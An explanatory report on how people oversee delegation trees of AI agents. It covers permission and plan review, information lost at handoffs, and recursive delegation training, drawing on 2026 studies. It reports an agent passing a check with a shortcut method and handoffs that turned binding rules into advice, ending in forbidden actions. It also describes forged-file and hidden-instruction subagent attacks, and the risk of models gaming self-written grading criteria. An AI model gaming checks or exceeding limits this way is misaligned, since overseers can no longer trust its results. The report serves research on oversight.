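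In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they audited how the agent had reached its result. An outcome check or a search for dangerous commands would have missed it.

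Audits of this kind quickly become laborious when several agents are involved. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents worked together on a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages. To find out how they reached the answer, a user would have had to read 7,230 words, and might still not have understood why the agents made particular choices.

People monitoring an agent could read less if they knew which signals to watch. In another task, an agent had to classify a fly's leg as planted on the ground or swinging through the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong before the classification began, and the researcher could see this at a glance without following every command. But the plot didn't reveal every error. It could look plausible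 even when every label was off by one video frame, an error that occurs because one programming language counts from zero and another from one.

Steering was difficult for a different reason, as the team disagreed about how much of the method to include in an agent's instructions. Short instructions left the agent to guess, and in one small experiment it did slightly worse with them. Detailed instructions made the run more expensive, and writing them reduced the work the scientists saved by delegating. In a delegation tree, each rewriting of the task also has to preserve those details.

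Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can and can't do, can observe the relevant steps, and have real control over them. A permission prompt gives people the chance to intervene but often little of the knowledge they need to use it well. The low detection rate in Anthropic's test fits this argument. Unless these conditions improve, people may be blamed for failures they had no practical way to prevent.

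The fieldwork doesn't show how common such errors are. It comes mainly from one laboratory, whose team examined agents' work after each run instead of supervising it live. Passi and Singh also didn't test whether their recommendations, such as letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, would help people catch more errors. The examples show that a wrong method can produce an acceptable answer, and that recognising the wrong method may take someone who knows the field.

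### Reviewing plans and high-stakes actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A plan describes the work in terms that the user can compare with their own goals, and the user sees it before the agent has changed anything. The developer in the billing migration may not know whether a shell command is safe, but can easily notice that a plan leaves out matching invoices to the cent.

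The 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, which is necessary for catching errors but not enough. It doesn't measure how often they catch errors, because users may also reject a plan when they have changed their minds or want more detail. Nobody in Anthropic's study planted a serious flaw in a plan to see how many people would find it.

Individual approval also remains useful where a mistake would be serious. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. Its March article called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. In auto mode, users can write rules that always require their approval for certain commands, such as those that send code to a shared server, and leave the rest to the classifier.

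Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but may not be enough to make people good reviewers. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before they had seen many prompts. People probably also need a clear explanation of what each action would change and whether they could undo it, and enough time to consider it. Having fewer decisions makes it easier to give each one that time. If an agent works for two hours between decisions and each decision takes 12 minutes, the formula gives 120 ÷ 12 + 1 = 11 agents per person, before waiting and switching reduce the number.

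In plan review for a delegation tree, the user normally approves the root agent's plan, which may not include decisions that other agents make later. For example, when the developer approves the billing migration, the translator hasn't yet discovered that taxes and discounts should be separate tasks. By default, subagents have no tool for submitting a plan to the user. A developer who wants to review such a decision has to arrange it in advance, perhaps by telling the root agent to have the translator report its proposed split before any agent starts on the parts.

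## What is lost when one agent hands work to another

A simple model of what handoffs lose assumes that each one preserves the same share of the person's intent, 1 − ε, and loses the share ε (the Greek letter epsilon). After k handoffs, the total loss is

1 − (1 − ε)^k

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses this formula with ε = 0.03, which gives a loss of 14.1% after five handoffs and 26.3% after ten. The totals are below 15% and 30% because each handoff loses 3% of what is left.

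The formula counts handoffs, not layers. Sending a request down to the third layer, Claude Code's default limit, and a report back up takes six handoffs. A round trip through OpenClaw's default of five layers takes ten.

| Loss per handoff | One layer (2 handoffs) | Three layers (6 handoffs) | Five layers (10 handoffs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| 3% | 5.9% | 16.7% | 26.3% |
| 6% | 11.6% | 31.0% | 46.1% |
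| 10% | 19.0% | 46.9% | 65.1% |

The answer depends heavily on ε, and the 3% is assumed, not measured. It is also hard to say what 3% of an intention would be. In the billing migration, the rule about the live customer database is only one sentence long, but losing it would matter far more than losing a page about file names.

### Where the model comes from

The model comes from economics. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) asked why firms don't grow without limit. He defined α as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. In a firm with n levels, an order crosses n − 1 links, so the loss of control is 1 − α^(n−1). This is the formula above, with α in place of 1 − ε and n − 1 in place of k.

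*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's reasoning about adding a level of management to a firm. The extra level lets the firm employ more people, but it also moves the top executive further from the work, because information and instructions must pass through one more person. Williamson thought this would cause losses even if everyone in the firm wanted the same thing. He relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass texts and drawings along a chain. In one, 18 people in turn copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a cat. Bartlett noticed that participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important, so a person's confidence in their report is weak evidence that it is accurate.

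In reply, Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, argued that the height of the hierarchy may limit a firm's size if employees can tell when they are being monitored, but not if they can't. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this argument and cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. Even if Calvo and Wellisz are right about effort, unpredictable monitoring only gives employees a reason to work properly all the time. That doesn't help an employee who has misunderstood an order, and the rounding error in the billing migration was closer to a misunderstanding than to shirking.

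Correction between layers would also change the result. The economists Marris and Mueller suggested in 1980 that good monitoring could shrink errors as a message travels. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. They are right if each layer sees only the version from the layer above, but an agent that can look up the developer's own words can repair a damaged message. If such checks restored half of what each handoff lost, ε would fall from 3% to 1.5%, and ten handoffs would lose 14.0% instead of 26.3%.

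The formula also assumes that each handoff loses information independently, but agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. If a model always drops a certain kind of condition, and such conditions make up 3% of the request, the first handoff loses all of them and the next nine lose nothing more, so the total loss stays at 3%. But every branch of the delegation tree then lacks the same conditions, so an overseer who compared the branches would find no disagreement.

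### Questions that change on the way down

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) measured how delegation affects an agent's answers to simple factual questions. Each task was a short list of facts to look up, such as the publication years of five books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In the other, an orchestrator without web access had to hand the items to subagents and received only their final answers. The orchestrator and subagents used the same model, so a weaker subagent could not explain any loss.

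The study tested four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four kinds of facts. On older facts, which the models might remember from training, single agents and delegating ones both averaged 77% correct. On facts that became available after training, single agents averaged 75% and delegating ones 66%. The delegating setup could make up to twice as many searches in total, so a shortage of searches doesn't explain the gap. The effect varied by model. Qwen, the smallest, did better with mandatory delegation in six of eight comparisons.

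One cause was that orchestrators added details to the questions they passed on. A user asked when *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, came out. GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release year of a song with the same title by the band Lord Huron. The subagent answered 2015, the correct year for the song but not the novel. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% for newer ones. When it searched by itself, it could still compare the results with the user's question, and it was right 63% of the time for newer books.

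In the Jimenez case, an overseer who read only the subagent's transcript would see a clear question and a correct answer. They could find the mistake only by comparing the task message with the original request.

### Failures that never reach the orchestrator

Information is also lost when a subagent reports back to its orchestrator. A single agent that is refused access to a website sees the refusal and can try another source, but an orchestrator learns of it only if the subagent's report mentions it. In one case, an orchestrator told its subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The subagent didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

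When a site refused access, single agents still answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate and 52% when it could choose whether to. Refusals didn't necessarily occur on the same items in each setup, so harder items may account for some of the difference.

Stojanovska and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, telling subagents to report pages they can't open, on questions about economic growth. When GPT-5 was required to delegate, its accuracy rose from 35% to 44% with this instruction, still far below the 89% it reached as a single agent. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 73% to 64%.

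### Requirements that turn into advice

A handoff can also mention a condition without making clear that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with invented office tasks in which a requirement, such as a security approval, was still unmet. One agent saw the full record and correctly identified the unmet requirement. A second step produced a handoff, and another agent then chose an action without seeing the full record. In one example, the handoff mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the last agent tried to send the document.

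When the handoff stated the restriction directly, no agent took a forbidden action. Among handoffs that left the approval to the next agent without naming anyone responsible for it, about 77% no longer presented the restriction as binding, and 61% of the runs ended in a forbidden action. These rates don't show how often ordinary orchestrators make such mistakes, because the researchers chose styles of rewriting that they expected to cause trouble. They had also told the last agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let a mere caveat stop it.

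Their repair experiment is more useful to system designers. They took 64 damaged handoffs and added four items: an explicit instruction to stop, the unmet requirement, who could resolve it and what to do meanwhile. The share of runs in which the last agent recognised the obstacle rose from 6% to 99%, and forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. The instruction to stop mattered most. Recognition reached only 41% without it, but stayed at or above 90% when any one of the other three items was left out.

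Prompting the last agent to check for authorisation worked almost as well, cutting forbidden actions to 1.6%, but it left the handoff unchanged. An outcome check would pass both repairs, even though any other agent that received the same handoff without the prompt could still make the mistake.

### Weaker subagents and missing warnings

Developers often give subagents a smaller, cheaper model than the orchestrator's. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested the risk of this in Claude Code and Codex. They put forged material that contradicted a genuine record into a collection of files and asked the agents about the disputed fact. The forgeries contained warning signs that a careful reader could notice.

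In one Claude Code test, the strong model Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, pointed out the warning sign in all 180 trials and accepted the false claim once. When the researchers removed its file tools, it had to rely on a subagent running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's summaries kept the warning sign in only 96 of 180 trials, and Opus gave the false answer in 75. The table shows the number of false answers in 180 trials for this test and two others.

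| Test | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model with weaker subagent | Strong model with equally strong subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, several forged files | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, one forged file | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, one forged file | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

The last column is the most informative because it shows that delegation alone did almost no harm here. However, it counts false answers, not warnings. A strong subagent might also have left the warning out of some summaries but still reported the right answer because it recognised the forgery.

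A missing warning explains only some of the 75 false answers. When Haiku's summary left the warning out, Opus was wrong in 54 of 84 trials (64%). When the summary included it, Opus was still wrong in 21 of 96 (22%), although it had almost never made the mistake when it read the files itself. In the test with one forged file, Opus's error rates were similar with and without the warning. The researchers didn't control which summaries kept the warning, so the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways.

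The effect appears only when a strong model can recognise a forgery that a weaker one misses. Some of the other forgeries fooled the strong model in Codex almost every time, with or without a subagent.

Several remedies worked in a smaller test, where Opus had been wrong in 15 of 40 trials. A verifier that required the subagent to quote the original record reduced this to 3. A verifier that had only been told to expect unreliable files reduced it to 1, but the difference is too small to show that either is better. When Opus was told to read the record itself, it made no mistakes. Reading the record uses some of the context that delegation saves, but it may be worthwhile for the few facts an answer depends on.

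### Which reports an orchestrator believes

Orchestrators sometimes don't accept a correct report. In experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues, a subagent found that a book had come out in 2016, but the orchestrator recalled the date as 2022 and concluded that the subagent was wrong. Such outright challenges were rare, at 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers. More often, the orchestrator delegated the same question again, after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% about newer ones. This takes extra time and computation but doesn't usually lose the answer.

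An orchestrator may also judge a report by its source. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) describes 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator could consult four subagents, one of which had private instructions that made its advice risky. Subagents could carry labels, such as whether they belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's advice in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were swapped. The share of tasks in which that advice determined what the agents did rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. In the paper's printed examples, the set of models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole increase.

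When one subagent gave risky advice and another contradicted it, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and agent program. Consulting all four subagents helped only partly. When one of them recommended something dangerous, another offered safer advice in 84.0% of tasks, but the safer advice decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The risk later spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards.

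Mao and colleagues also tried hiding the labels. This improved 20 of 24 measurements, but the harm at the end of the task rose slightly in two of the three agent programs. Proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine increased that harm in all three programs, by 0.2 to 6.5 points on a 100-point scale. A genuine label shows who gave the advice but not whether the advice is sound, and the same is true of signed reports passed up a chain.

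Anthropic studied a related problem in groups of agents without an orchestrator. Each group of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and voted. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 runs, while groups running other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because agents didn't share what they knew or didn't give enough weight to what one member told them.

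In a second Anthropic test, the problem was trusting too readily. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't warned that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped enough that it could detect lies by comparing them. When the rate of lying was higher, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy on the routes, while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. Making agents more sceptical in general would help here but hurt in the group decisions, where they needed to believe one member against an apparent consensus.

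### Evidence on longer chains

None of these experiments tests what happens as a delegation tree gets deeper. Stojanovska and colleagues studied one layer of subagents, and Mao and colleagues allowed only one. Wang and Mannby simulated a chain in which one agent misled a worker, whose report then went to another agent. Five different models, tested as the final agent, repeated the error in 751 of the 757 cases where the worker had accepted it, but in none of them when they also received the original source. An error can evidently pass through a handoff almost unchanged, but this chain still included only one report on delegated work.

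Sun and colleagues come closer, with a condition that represents compression over several handoffs and that weakened the restriction in 97.2% of cases. However, a model wrote the whole sequence in a single response, and the compression methods differed in wording and format as well as in the number of steps, so we can't tell how much each extra handoff contributed.

The best evidence that losses accumulate comes from records of existing systems. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) uses 1,012 records of multi-agent runs, which other researchers had already labelled for coordination failures, to estimate that about 6% of handoffs, or one in 16, go off target. If each handoff independently goes off target with probability q, the chance that at least one of h handoffs does so is 1 − (1 − q)^h, which has the same form as the compounding model. At the estimated rate, that chance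 is 27% over five handoffs and 47% over ten.

This q is a probability of failure, not the share of intent that each handoff loses. The estimate is also weakly supported, because failures clearly increased with the number of handoffs in only one of the five systems, and a run that is already going wrong may generate more handoffs as the agents try to recover. The count includes handoffs of any kind, even repeated exchanges between the same agents, so it doesn't measure the number of layers in a delegation tree.

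He also estimated how many findings would reach the root agent. Compared with an agent that works alone, a system with one layer of subagents would keep 54% of the findings, one with two layers 29%, and one with three layers 15%. These figures are probably too low. They are based partly on the finding that agents given a single search result mentioned it in their next message 57% of the time, but an agent that ignores an irrelevant result hasn't lost anything. He still recommends one or two layers of subagents for large tasks, because the root agent then takes in fewer items that might contain errors.

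An agent that works alone also loses information as its context window fills. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) measured both this loss and the loss from handoffs on a task of reconciling a financial ledger. The paper predicted that splitting the work among agents would start to help at a task depth of 10, and splitting it did produce more accurate results at depths of 20, 50 and 100. Depth here describes the task, not the layers of agents. The result shows that avoiding handoffs can lose more than it saves.

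The evidence is therefore strongest for weak subagents as a cause, since replacing them with strong ones removed nearly all the false answers in Wang and Mannby's tests. Rewriting and summarising can cause losses even when the models are equally strong, as GPT-5's question about the wrong *The Night We Met* shows. It remains a reasonable guess that depth adds a loss of its own. To test this, researchers would need to give the same model the same task with one, two, three and more layers of real subagents, and check which of the user's conditions remained at each layer.

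## Recursive Agent Optimization: what deeper delegation adds to capability

If handoffs lose information, the simplest precaution is to allow few of them, but that gives up whatever agents could have achieved with more layers. Earlier experiments had found little benefit beyond one layer of subagents. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) got a different result by training a model to delegate. On the hardest tasks in one of its benchmarks, a tree of agents succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 20% for a single agent. The trees grew up to ten levels deep.

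### One model at every node

Many earlier systems gave an already trained model a tool for starting subagents and used prompts to explain how to use it. Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO) trains the model while it delegates. The same model runs every agent in the tree, and each agent has its own task and a fresh context window.

An agent in this system works by writing and running short Python programs. It can call a function that takes a written goal, starts a subagent on it and returns the subagent's output. The agent chooses whether to call this function, what goal to write, and whether to run subagents in parallel or one at a time. Subagents have the same function, so they can delegate too. The researchers limit only the depth of delegation and the number of steps each agent can take.

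RAO uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the steps in the better ones more likely. The model attempts the same task eight times, producing eight trees of agents, and every agent gets a reward. The training program compares each agent's reward with the average reward of the root agents in the other seven trees. It makes the agent's steps more likely if its reward is above that average and less likely if it is below.

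Lower layers often contain many more agents than the top, so the program gives each layer the same total weight. Otherwise the model would mostly learn from small subtasks. On one benchmark, the success rate was 89% with this weighting and 75% without it.

### The reward for one agent

Each agent's reward is

own success + λ × (average success of the subagents it started directly)

Success is a number from 0 to 1, and λ sets the weight of good delegation. An agent without subagents gets only the first term.

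Suppose λ is 0.4 and RAO is training a model on the billing migration. The tax subagent gets the rounding wrong, which makes both the translator's invoice code and the whole migration fail their checks. The other agents do their parts correctly.

| Agent | Own success | Average success of its subagents | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax subagent | 0 | – | 0 |
| Discount subagent | 1 | – | 1 |
| Translator | 0 | 1/2 | 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 |
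| Mapper | 1 | – | 1 |
| Tester | 1 | – | 1 |
| Root agent | 0 | 2/3 | 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.27 |

If the root agents in the other seven attempts had an average reward of 0.6, the discount subagent's reward is 0.4 above that average and the tax subagent's is 0.6 below it. The model therefore learns from the good work on discounts even though the migration failed. When Gandhi and colleagues instead gave every subagent the root agent's reward, the success rate fell from 89% to 79%.

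The formula uses the average success of the subagents because a bonus for each successful subagent led the model to start many subagents on easy, unnecessary tasks. The time per training step rose sharply, and the success rate collapsed after 40 steps.

Averaging removes the incentive to start more subagents, but an agent can still gain by giving them easy work. An agent that does its whole task alone gets a reward of 1, while one that also hands off a trivial piece gets 1.4. Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus on one benchmark, to get the model delegating early in training, and set λ to 0 on the other two.

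### Results on three benchmarks

In TextCraft-Synth, an agent combines ingredients by following invented recipes, and some ingredients have recipes of their own. Medium tasks have four to six layers of recipes and hard ones seven to nine. The researchers trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on medium tasks only. The questions in Oolong-Real are about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and those in DeepDive require a chain of web searches.

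For comparison, the researchers trained the same models to work as single agents. The times below cover only tasks where both versions succeeded or, for Oolong-Real, earned some credit.

| Benchmark | Depth limit in training / evaluation | Single agent's score | Recursive agent's score | Single agent's time | Recursive agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, all tasks | 6 / 12 | 73% | 96% | 36 s | 20 s |
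| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks | 6 / 12 | 20% | 88% | 180 s | 73 s |
| Oolong-Real | 2 / 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 13 s | 175 s |
| DeepDive | 4 / 4 | 24% | 40% | 13 s | 233 s |

TextCraft-Synth gives the clearest evidence that recursion helps. The single agent's context window was large enough for every task, so lack of room doesn't explain its failures. On hard tasks the recursive agent took 694 steps, compared with 252 for the single agent, but it finished 2.5 times faster because most of its subagents ran in parallel. With a window of only 8,000 tokens (word fragments), the single agent's overall success rate fell to 24%, while the recursive agent's stayed at 95%.

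Giving the single agent more attempts didn't close the gap with the recursive agent. Gandhi and colleagues gave it 25 tries at each task and counted a task as solved if any try worked. It still solved only 48% of the hard tasks and used about twice as many steps as the recursive agent.

The Oolong-Real result provides less evidence about depth, because nearly all the successful trees had one layer, in which each subagent read a piece of the transcript. The single agent had trained with a context window too small for a whole transcript, so it had learned to search for patterns in the text instead of reading it, which was less accurate but 14 times faster. A single agent trained with a larger window might have done better.

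On DeepDive each search depends on the last, so only 1.6% of the subagents ran in parallel and the recursive agent was 18 times slower. Its trees had an average depth of 2.9 on questions that both versions answered and 4, the limit, on questions that only the recursive agent answered. More layers might therefore have helped with some harder questions, although the test had only 50 questions.

Recursion added little on easy tasks. In TextCraft-Synth, the single agent solved 97% of them and was slightly faster than the recursive agent. In another test, which required finding one relevant email in an inbox, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

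These results compare delegation with no delegation, but we can't tell how much each layer added because Gandhi and colleagues didn't run the same trained model with limits of one, two and three layers. They also allowed each agent in a tree only 25 steps on TextCraft-Synth and DeepDive, so a task that took hundreds of steps had to involve many agents. If each agent had been allowed more steps, a shallower tree might have done as well.

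### Depth without training

Two other studies varied the depth limit, using models with no special training in recursion. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested two open models on long texts. On the harder of two benchmarks, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 42% with one layer of recursion and 34% with two. On the easier one, it scored 100% with no recursion, 85% with one layer and 70% with two, and the average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 and then 345. Kimi K2 didn't benefit from a second layer on either benchmark. Wang used only 20 questions per condition, so the exact differences are uncertain.

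*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested limits of one, two and three layers with a newer model and up to four agents. As the limit rose, scores on a set of everyday tasks fell from 72 to 66 to 63, while the amount of text the agents processed rose by almost half. Scores on research reports fell from 55.2 to 54.9 to 52.2.

Training may explain why these results differ from RAO's. In a later comparison on TextCraft-Synth with a limit of three layers, an untrained model averaged 23% as a single agent and 26% when it could delegate. After RAO training, it averaged 69%. But the tasks also differ, since a recipe divides naturally into smaller recipes, while an everyday request may have only three or four separable parts.

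Instructions can survive many handoffs if agents pass on the originals with the task. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes a run with 69 successive handoffs in which each agent passed on the complete record as data instead of rewriting it. The last agent still found the material it needed and answered correctly. In a comparison system, every agent had to copy the user's prompt into the next agent's prompt, and after dozens of handoffs two of the instructions had disappeared.

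### Who judges the inner agents

RAO needs a success score for every agent, including those working on subtasks that the model creates. In TextCraft-Synth, a program can check exactly whether a subagent made the items its parent requested. Oolong-Real and DeepDive have no such check for subtasks, so another language model, GPT-5-mini, judges the subagents' work.

Either way, the judge assesses whether the subagent did what its parent asked, not whether the parent asked for the right thing. Under RAO, the subagent that correctly dated the song *The Night We Met* instead of the novel would receive the full reward. The orchestrator would lose the reward for its own answer, but with λ at 0.4 it would still receive 0.4 for a successful subagent.

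Human judgement enters mainly through the original task and the check on the final answer, and the model writes everything in between. If neither the final check nor the judges test a condition, that condition has no effect on the rewards. A model trained this way on billing migrations could learn to match every invoice but never learn to tell its subagents that the live customer database is off limits.

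There are too many subtasks for people to fill this gap by reading them. On one benchmark, RAO training required about 148,000 calls to the judge model, which read 634 million tokens. An overseer could review a sample or improve the judge's instructions, but a model would still have to reach nearly all the individual verdicts.

### When the model also writes the grading criteria

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to do the work and most of the judging. In its method, SERA, a parent writes a short list of success criteria before it starts a subagent, with weights that add up to 1, and can't change them afterwards. When the subagent finishes, a separate call to the same model scores the work from 0 to 1 on each criterion. An incomplete job scores zero overall.

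For example, the translator might require the tax subagent's code to handle every tax category (weight 0.5), run without errors (0.3) and be easy to read (0.2). If the subagent scores 1, 1 and 0.5, its total is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. The rounding error doesn't lower the score, because the translator didn't list correct rounding as a requirement.

SERA still uses an outside check to teach the model to write better criteria. The model makes several attempts at the same subtask, and a program or another model marks which ones succeeded. The model earns a reward if its criteria rank the successes above the failures. Lyu and colleagues didn't base this reward on the final result of the whole task because they expected that a model which both wrote the criteria and did the work could then learn to raise its scores without improving the work.

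RAO scores the choice of subtasks only indirectly, but a further reward covers it. If the whole task succeeds, each delegation earns credit based on the share of the agents at the bottom of the tree that worked under it. This favours delegating substantial parts of the task, but doesn't measure whether the parent passed on the user's conditions.

SERA averaged 74% on TextCraft-Synth, compared with 69% for RAO. On TextWorld-Sync, a set of text-based coordination tasks, it averaged 65%, compared with 52% for RAO, and cut calls to the outside judge from about 148,000 to 36,000. When Lyu and colleagues removed both the training in writing criteria and the reward for choosing subtasks, SERA's average there fell to 51%. Restoring only the training in criteria raised it to 60%.

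Lyu and colleagues warn that a model that writes and applies its own criteria could still game them. They tested one small model on two artificial benchmarks, where a program could verify the final result. With a weaker final check, inflated scores would be harder to detect.

The method does give an overseer a useful short statement of the parent's criteria for success, written before the work starts. A person or a second model could check a sample of these statements for missing conditions. For example, the developer might notice that the translator's list omits rounding. Lyu and colleagues didn't test such reviews.

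### The evidence for using fewer agents

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on an equivalent task. Each agent needs its own copy of the context, and agents use additional tokens for messages and summaries. When Anthropic divided software work among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens to coordinate than to do the work.

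RAO's token use varied more widely. On tasks where both the recursive agent and the single agent had some success, the recursive agent used about 21 times as many tokens as the single agent on Oolong-Real and 28 times as many on DeepDive. On hard TextCraft-Synth tasks it used only a seventh as many, because the single agent rereads its growing history at every step. But most of that history can come from a cache, which takes little compute, and without cached text the recursive agent used about ten times as many tokens on these tasks too.

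Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advised companies to consider folding planners, routers and specialist subagents into one main agent. In several customers' systems, a single agent with reusable instructions often gave better results, faster and at lower cost. Anthropic still recommends subagents when a long context measurably hurts performance, when tasks can run in parallel and the system can discard their contexts afterwards, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions.

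*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also found that the value of extra agents depends on the task. Its controlled experiments compared single agents with four kinds of team, on equal computing budgets, across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, an orchestrator with subagents raised success from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 81%. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and agents that worked without communicating did 70% worse. Averaged across all the experiments, teams and single agents performed almost equally well.

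PlanCraft, like TextCraft-Synth, involves crafting items from recipes. In one PlanCraft task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the item. The orchestrator split the same task among three agents, which handled the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, although only the crafting required real work. The hard TextCraft-Synth tasks, by contrast, took hundreds of steps and contained large parts that agents could complete separately. Gandhi and colleagues had also trained their model to delegate, and they didn't hold computation equal.

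Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 further comparisons, though each used only 20 tasks. The journal version, published in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, presents it as a practical rule, not a universal principle. RAO is an exception, since delegation raised success on medium TextCraft-Synth tasks from 87% to 98%.

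The rule also failed in conversations with simulated customers. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) found that teams scored an average of 28 percentage points below single agents. In the two comparisons where the rule predicted a benefit from teams, they scored 13 and 22 points lower. Part of the gap may have been due to a design flaw, since the orchestrator planned without seeing descriptions of its subagent's tools.

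Differences in how well single agents use their context may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that with equal amounts of reasoning, a single agent that uses its context perfectly has the advantage because no information is lost between agents. Teams become competitive when the single agent uses its context poorly. RAO's advantage was largest on long tasks and with small context windows, which fits this account.

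Even strong recent models differ in how well they delegate. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents tried to earn as much as possible per hour of processor time from a server that runs a language model. When they had to use subagents, Claude Opus 5.5's earnings rose from $7.31 to $10.32, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. Opus gave subagents their own processor when they needed one to test their work. GPT-6.1 Sol did all such testing itself, and much of what its 18 subagents produced never reached the server.

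### What a shallow limit costs

Limiting delegation to one layer would probably reduce capability most on long tasks whose parts can themselves be split into independent parts. The table gives a rough estimate of the loss for the kinds of task in these studies.

| Kind of task | Evidence | Likely cost of allowing only one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Large jobs with many levels of separable parts | RAO solved 88% of hard crafting tasks with deep trees | Large, at least for models trained to delegate |
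| Long chains of research questions | RAO's trees reached the limit of four on questions a single agent missed | Probably some |
| Long documents that agents can read in pieces | Nearly all of RAO's successful trees had one layer | Little |
| Short or easy tasks | Single agents did about as well | Little or none |
| Work in which most steps depend on earlier ones | Single agents usually did better than teams | Little or none |

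Coding tasks often belong in the last row. Yuan and colleagues found that on command-line tasks a single agent beat every method that used subagents. In one task, agents had to build a version of the game *Doom* for a simulated processor. The agent that configured the build never received the processor's memory layout, so another agent kept rebuilding and testing a program that couldn't work. Adding more subagents would not have supplied the layout. Coding jobs with many similar, separate files, such as the Bun migration, may be much easier to divide among subagents.

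Claude Code's default limit of three layers would allow most of the delegation trees in these studies, but perhaps not those for the hardest crafting tasks. With a limit of three, Lyu and colleagues' version of RAO solved 70% of the hard tasks and 3% of an "extreme" set. Gandhi and colleagues reached 88% on hard tasks with a limit of 12. The studies also differed in training and in the number of steps allowed, so the depth limit may explain only part of the difference.

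More layers also give an overseer more to inspect. On DeepDive questions that both versions answered, they gave the same answers, but the recursive agent averaged 121 steps and the single agent 5. Raising the limit only for tasks that need it would avoid much of this extra work. The strongest evidence for deep trees comes from crafting, where a program could check every subtask exactly, so a person would have little need to read the steps. It is less clear how much depth adds when a model has to judge the subtasks, which is where a person would most need to look inside the tree.

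## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run: checking the result of 10,000 agents

A program can check a mathematical proof exactly, however many agents helped to write it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof by about 10,000 agents, too many for anyone to follow. It resolves one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of them in 2000.

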